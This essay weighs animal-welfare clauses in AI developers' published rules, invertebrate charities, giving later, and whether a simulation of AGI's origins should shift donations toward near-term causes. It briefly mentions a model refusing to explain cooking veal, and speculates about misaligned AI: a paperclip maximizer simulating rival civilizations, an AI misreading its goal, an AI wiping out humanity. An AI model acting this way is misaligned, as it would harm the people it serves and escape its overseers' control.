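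Changing AI developers' rules could be a cheap way to help animals. In 2026 Simnegar noticed that OpenAI was explicitly asking its models to weigh animal welfare, apparently for the first time in the Model Spec, its published rules for how they should behave. The Spec's list of side effects for models to consider now included "Effects on other people, animals, or the environment". In one of its examples, a user wants help finding a breeder of Scottish Fold cats, and the recommended answer includes a warning that the gene behind the breed's ears can also cause painful joints, and that some countries have banned breeding them for this reason. In another, the recommended answer to a question about redesigning a park includes a reminder to consider the animals living there. Simnegar found it encouraging that OpenAI had joined Anthropic, whose constitution for its Claude models also gives weight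 to animal welfare.

These are modest changes. Listing animals among the things an action might affect doesn't specify how much weight a model should give a hen's suffering against a customer's wish for cheap eggs. The two examples are about pets and a park, while most of the suffering that worries Simnegar happens on farms. In another comment, Simnegar warned against relying on OpenAI's goodwill and advised assuming that companies will put their short-term interests first unless they have a strong internal will to do otherwise. Simnegar saw little sign of that will at OpenAI, which was preparing to go public and competing hard with Anthropic.

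Lizka and West gave two main reasons why changes like these might outlast today's models. Developers may keep using similar written rules and tests, and copy old passages into new versions out of inertia. Today's models also produce training data for their successors, so some of their tendencies may carry over. But future developers could train AI by unrelated methods, or remove a rule that annoys customers, such as one that made a model refuse to explain how to cook veal. So the rules most likely to survive are those that inconvenience developers least, like a sentence about cats' joints, and these may also help animals least. A long-term commitment from a developer, or a regulation, would be harder to drop.

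Even if AI systems kept the values they were given, those values might have little effect. Lizka and West compared AI systems to farmers, who could care more about their animals and still be unable to treat them well because cruelty-free farms struggle to compete. If kindness to animals makes an AI less efficient, competition may favor systems without it. Lizka also thought, very tentatively, that stories about kind artificial agents who bring people and other beings into harmony might be about as likely to influence future AI as changes to how developers train it now.

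Animal-friendly rules could do harm if they became permanent. West's example was the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, under which no being should have its genetic structure modified in a way that threatens its integrity or healthy functioning. This rule might forbid altering farmed animals to feel less pain. Another commenter, Alistair Stewart, imagined that an AI with the goal of reducing farmed animals' suffering might keep farms open because it could not pursue that goal without them. Dickens doubted that this mistake was worth worrying about, since an AI that could misread its instructions so badly would almost certainly wipe out humanity anyway. West's example is harder to dismiss, because an AI could cause that harm by faithfully following a badly chosen rule.

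Lizka and West therefore preferred teaching AI broad moral concern to teaching it specific rules about hens. They thought this work was worthwhile for people well placed to do it, but would not take money from other promising projects to fund it. They were more enthusiastic about research into preventing bad rules from becoming permanent. For example, the US Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products, and a law providing for such purchases could keep factory farms running after people stopped wanting the meat.

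### Shrimp, insects and giving later

Simnegar's later comments on donations are mostly about very small animals. Simnegar reported having moved most animal welfare donations to invertebrates, and giving to the Shrimp Welfare Project, the Insect Institute and Arthropoda, which funds invertebrate research. Simnegar credited another forum writer's arguments and the blog of Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in insects and wild animals.

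Part of the reason is Simnegar's view of how neuron counts relate to moral weight. Some researchers estimate an animal's welfare range as the ratio of its neuron count to a human's, raised to a power *k*. For an animal with a millionth of our neurons, *k* = 1 gives a welfare range one millionth of ours, *k* = 0.5 gives a thousandth, and *k* = 0.1 gives about a quarter. Simnegar doubts that *k* is above 1, because *k* = 2 would, by Simnegar's reading of one chart, make a chicken's range about 1/100,000 of a person's. Simnegar also takes seriously very low values of *k* and the idea that simple minds may have more intense experiences because nothing else dilutes them. Both possibilities would make shrimp and insects matter more, though Simnegar remains deeply uncertain about moral weights.

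Simnegar agrees that the strongest argument against cage-free campaigns is their uncertain effect on wild animals, but is still glad when others fund the campaigns. Simnegar feels a special duty to hens, partly because Simnegar once contributed to their suffering and partly because factory farming would not exist without people. None of these reasons concerns AI, and Simnegar did not give amounts or describe the change as a move away from AI work.

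OscarD, a commenter on Lizka and West's review, argued that someone who cares particularly about animals and expects advanced AI within ten years should probably invest now and give later. OscarD thinks the world after AGI will be so strange that it is presumptuous to believe anyone can choose where to give better today than after seeing it. OscarD also expects the future's values to reflect, very roughly, who holds wealth and power, so making animals' supporters richer could by itself help animals. In advice on handling a windfall, Simnegar pointed out that many effective altruists made a lot of money by investing early in OpenAI and Anthropic, and that private investments open to wealthy people can beat index funds.

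Invested money can still become much less useful to animals. If there is a 10% chance each year that the money becomes useless, through extinction or a decision that nobody can reverse, it must earn about 11% a year to keep its expected value. New donors may also fund the same organization first. If a gift equals 9% of an organization's budget this year and the budget is about to grow ninefold, the same gift will be 1% of the budget next year. Under the doubling rule used above, the investment would have to grow ninefold in that year to do as much good. Donors have less reason to hurry if new donors are likely to overlook the organization, unless its work has a deadline. For instance, money to oppose Save Our Bacon has to arrive before Congress votes.

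## If our world is a simulation of AI's origins, should donors favor near-term causes?

Anyone who invests now in order to give after AGI assumes that the world will still exist then. Simnegar has written a forum post about a reason to doubt this, the hypothesis that we live in a simulation of the period when AGI arises. If the simulation ends after that period, we have no far future to improve. In replies to readers, Simnegar said the post claims only that the hypothesis is plausible enough for its implications to be worth discussing, and did not mention donations. The argument that donors should care more about the near term if simulations are short-lived comes from others, mainly Brian Tomasik.

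### From Bostrom's argument to Simnegar's

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. According to *Simulation argument*, a topic page on the EA Forum, it assumes that simulated people could have experiences and that sufficiently powerful computers are feasible. Bostrom argued that one of three things must then be true: humanity will very probably go extinct before it becomes "posthuman", meaning advanced enough to run such simulations; posthuman civilizations hardly ever run many simulations of their own history; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The third would follow if simulated civilizations greatly outnumbered original ones. For example, if one civilization runs 999 simulations of its past, only one in 1,000 of the civilizations that look like ours is the original. Bostrom doesn't claim to know which possibility is true, and Harris, in *The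 Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, gives Bostrom's credence in the third as about 20%.

In Simnegar's version, an AGI or our descendants are simulating the origin of AGI. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin, Denkenberger and colleagues had already ranked simulations of the first AGI's origin among the most likely kinds, along with low-compute simulations centered on one person and simulations meant to resurrect the dead. They thought aliens were more likely than our descendants to be running any simulation we are in.

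Simnegar thinks a misaligned AGI is the more likely simulator. *Our Reality* (Miller and avturchin, 2025) suggests why such an AI might run simulations. In its example, a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, might eventually meet AIs from other civilizations. By simulating many ways in which AI could arise, it could estimate those rivals' goals, how many resources to put into weapons and which trades to offer. The hypothesis would also explain why we find ourselves just before what may be the most important event in history, since most minds that seem to live at this moment would be inside simulations of it.

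### Is the hypothesis believable?

A critic of Simnegar's post relied heavily on an argument from the physicist Sean Carroll's *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016). Carroll argues that a simulated civilization has less computing power than the one simulating it, so if simulations contain further simulations, the lowest level will be unable to run any. If every civilization that can run simulations runs many, most observers live at that lowest level. We should therefore expect to be unable to simulate civilizations, which conflicts with the argument's starting premise that civilizations like ours can do so easily.

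Simnegar noted that Carroll expected standard responses to exist, and Simnegar gave one. The simulator can shut off the inner civilizations before they use their computing power, so they don't have to lack it. Bostrom had already suggested that nested simulations are a reason to expect ours to be "terminated when we are about to become posthuman". *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* lists this as one of three ways our simulation might soon end. The others are a simulated global catastrophe and the simulator reaching its goal, which probably concerns how AI begins.

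Simnegar's reply to Carroll removes the contradiction, because a civilization about to disappear can still study physics and correctly conclude that simulations are feasible, provided its physics resembles the simulator's. But the hypothesis now depends on early shutdown, so a donor who accepts the reply can't also expect the simulation to continue for long.

Carroll had another doubt, which shutdown doesn't address. He saw almost no justification for assuming that we are typical observers when observers vary a lot and we know a lot about our own situation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related objection to arguments that use our "standard story" about the world to predict large numbers of simulations. If that story is true, none of the simulated people will see the exact set of books on Carlsmith's shelf, so anyone who sees it is not one of them. Carlsmith concedes that this "feels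 cheatsy", and distinguishes these arguments from a second type. Simnegar's argument looks like the first type, because it extrapolates from known physics to what our descendants or an AGI will be able to simulate.

The same issue affects Simnegar's answer to an analogy with in vitro fertilization (IVF). According to the analogy, planning to run simulations gives a civilization no reason to suspect that it lives in one, just as planning to have a child by IVF gives someone no reason to think that their own parents used it. Simnegar answered that plans to simulate AGI's origins are evidence about where most observers "with experiences like ours" live, while one person's plan to use IVF is no evidence about their own birth. That difference is real, but it matters only if "like ours" is defined loosely enough to ignore the books on the shelf, and Simnegar did not say why it should be.

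The critic also objected to the ethics of such simulations and the resources they would use. A commenter in another forum discussion explained both objections, asking why our descendants would want to simulate the Holocaust, malaria and cluster headaches when they could use the computing power to create happy minds in the real world. The commenter added that something isn't likely just because it would take few resources. For example, our descendants could easily build a diamond statue of the virtual pop star Hatsune Miku the size of the solar system, but probably won't.

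Simnegar thought these objections had some force, but saw them as evidence for a misaligned simulator and not against the hypothesis as a whole. He also noted that people today tolerate factory farming and global poverty, so even an AGI aligned to humans might run a simulation like ours. The first reply is only half right, because the suffering also makes it less likely that we are in a simulation at all. Suppose a donor starts with a 50% chance that we are not in a simulation, 25% that a kind simulator made us and 25% that a misaligned one did, and thinks a kind simulator would allow this much suffering only one time in ten. Given the suffering, the chances become about 65%, 3% and 32%. The misaligned simulator is now ten times as likely as the kind one, but the total chance of living in a simulation has dropped from 50% to 35%.

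Another complaint was that the hypothesis resembles theism, since a god or an evil demon would explain our observations just as well. Simnegar granted some resemblance but thought the evidence for the two was very different. We can foresee the technology for simulations, Simnegar argued, and if we learned how to create pocket universes whose inhabitants worshipped us, that should make theism more credible too. Simnegar added that the AGI version makes specific predictions that theism doesn't, such as an impersonal simulator and a world in the middle of the AI transition. But people already knew about the AI transition when the hypothesis was written down, so that prediction is a weak test.

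Philosophers who take seriously the idea that we live in a simulation disagree widely about how likely it is. David Chalmers puts the chance at 25% or more, and Eric Schwitzgebel puts it at 0.1% to 1%. The chance that we live in a simulation of AGI's origins in particular must be lower.

### What shutdown does to the value of the far future

Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* questions the view that near-term effects barely matter compared with effects on the far future. If many copies of our world exist in short simulations, people who help others in the near term do so in every copy, while work on the far future helps only in the copies that have a far future.

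An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that in a world that lasts, a dollar spent on the far future does a million times as much good as a dollar spent on the near term. Suppose there is one such world and 999 simulations of it that stop at AGI. If people in all 1,000 worlds make the same choice, near-term help works 1,000 times and far-future work succeeds once. The advantage of the far future shrinks to

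1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000.

It might seem that a bigger future would restore the advantage, but a bigger future also has more room for simulations. Let *R* be the future's total resources, *v* the good that far-future work does per unit of those resources, *f* the share that goes to simulating our period, *c* the cost of each simulation, and *b* the good that near-term work does in each copy. There are then *fR*/*c* copies, and when that number is large, the advantage of far-future work is about

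*vR* / (*b* × *fR*/*c*) = *vc* / (*bf*).

*R* cancels out. As a forum commenter recalled Tomasik's argument, the share of resources spent on simulations is what matters, and doubling it halves the relative value of the far future.

Another commenter replied that we might live in a world that lasts, and that the stakes there are so much higher that this possibility still outweighs the other. At Chalmers's 25%, far-future work would keep three quarters of its value even if every simulation ended early. A donor would have to be 99.9999% sure of living in a short simulation to cancel out a million-fold advantage. Elsewhere on the forum, a donor who agreed that shutdown makes extinction less bad still gave everything to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports AI safety.

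The calculations give different results because they treat copies differently. A reader named Tristan suggested another way to think about the post's lessons, which Simnegar liked and found psychologically easier. Simnegar noticed that it depended on evidential decision theory (EDT), in which an agent treats a choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the choice causes.

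Simnegar also noticed that Tristan seemed to assume a large multiverse, and asked whether Tristan accepted the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SIA, a world is more likely the more beings it contains who could be you. Under the rival self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, without favoring worlds that contain more of them.

Suppose a donor gives even odds to two possibilities: our world is the only one, or it is one of the 1,000 in the earlier example. The far future's million-fold advantage then becomes:

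| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | about 500,000 | about 2,000 |
| EDT | about 2,000 | about 1,000 |

With SSA and CDT, there is at least an even chance that the world lasts, so about half the advantage remains. SIA makes the possibility with simulations 1,000 times as likely as the one without. EDT doesn't change the odds but counts the near-term good done in every copy. With a million worlds instead of 1,000, the figure for SSA and CDT hardly changes, but the figure falls to about 2 if either SIA or EDT is used, and to about 1 if both are.

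A donor can use the simulation hypothesis to argue for near-term causes only if they accept SIA or EDT and expect an enormous number of short simulations. Simnegar wrote in another discussion that SIA had always seemed more convincing, so the argument should be more persuasive to Simnegar than to someone who prefers SSA and CDT.

### Hens, children and AI in a short simulation

If the simulation stops at AGI, the advantage of hens over global health also returns to roughly its original size. A child saved from malaria would get only the 10 ordinary years before the transformation, instead of the 40 estimated earlier. That is 14% of the original 70 years, about the same fraction as the hen pledge keeps.

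But the simulation may leave out hens. A commenter on Arel's *Is Our Universe a Newcomb's Paradox Simulation* (2022) suggested that remote wild animals might not be simulated, which would weaken the case for helping them. A reader of Carroll's post pointed out that physicists who simulate merging black holes don't add ants. An AGI studying its own origins would need to simulate AI researchers in detail, but might need only a rough imitation of a chicken shed.

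The simulation might also leave out some people's minds. Robin Hanson, whose advice Arel summarizes, thought that living in a simulation might be a reason to care less about others and live more for today. One forum commenter argued against simulations of a single person, because everyone you know well would need a real mind, as would everyone they know well, and so on to the whole world. That chain would probably include the child with malaria, but it need not include hens. Even so, only strong doubt that simulated hens feel anything would reverse the ranking. If the child is certainly conscious and hens have a 1,000-fold advantage, helping hens still ranks higher unless the chance that they feel anything is below one in 1,000. For the 35-fold estimate, the threshold is about 3%.

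Effects on wild animals are a bigger problem. In a reply to Grilo, Simnegar wrote that nearly all of the effect of any near-term project a donor funds falls on animals, not people. Simnegar did not connect this to simulations, and agreed that soil invertebrates matter in expectation and that the animal welfare community should make some effort to include them in its estimates. But the remark becomes more important if the world is about to end, because of the neglected effects Simnegar named in 2023, shutdown removes those on the long-term future and leaves those on wild animals. The animals that then dominate the estimate, such as mites and worms in the soil, are also among those a simulator could most easily leave out.

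A donor who expects an early shutdown might still want to fund work on AI. Greene argued in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that developing simulations of our ancestors, or running experiments to find out whether we live in a simulation, could cause the simulator to end ours. If AGI is what triggers the shutdown, delaying AGI by a year would give about eight billion people another year of life. Using the earlier figure of 0.01 years of life per dollar for GiveWell's charities, that delay would be worth $800 billion, and even a one-in-1,000 chance of causing it would be worth $800 million. But factory farms would also run for another year, so a donor who accepts Simnegar's moral weights would have to subtract the animals' suffering.
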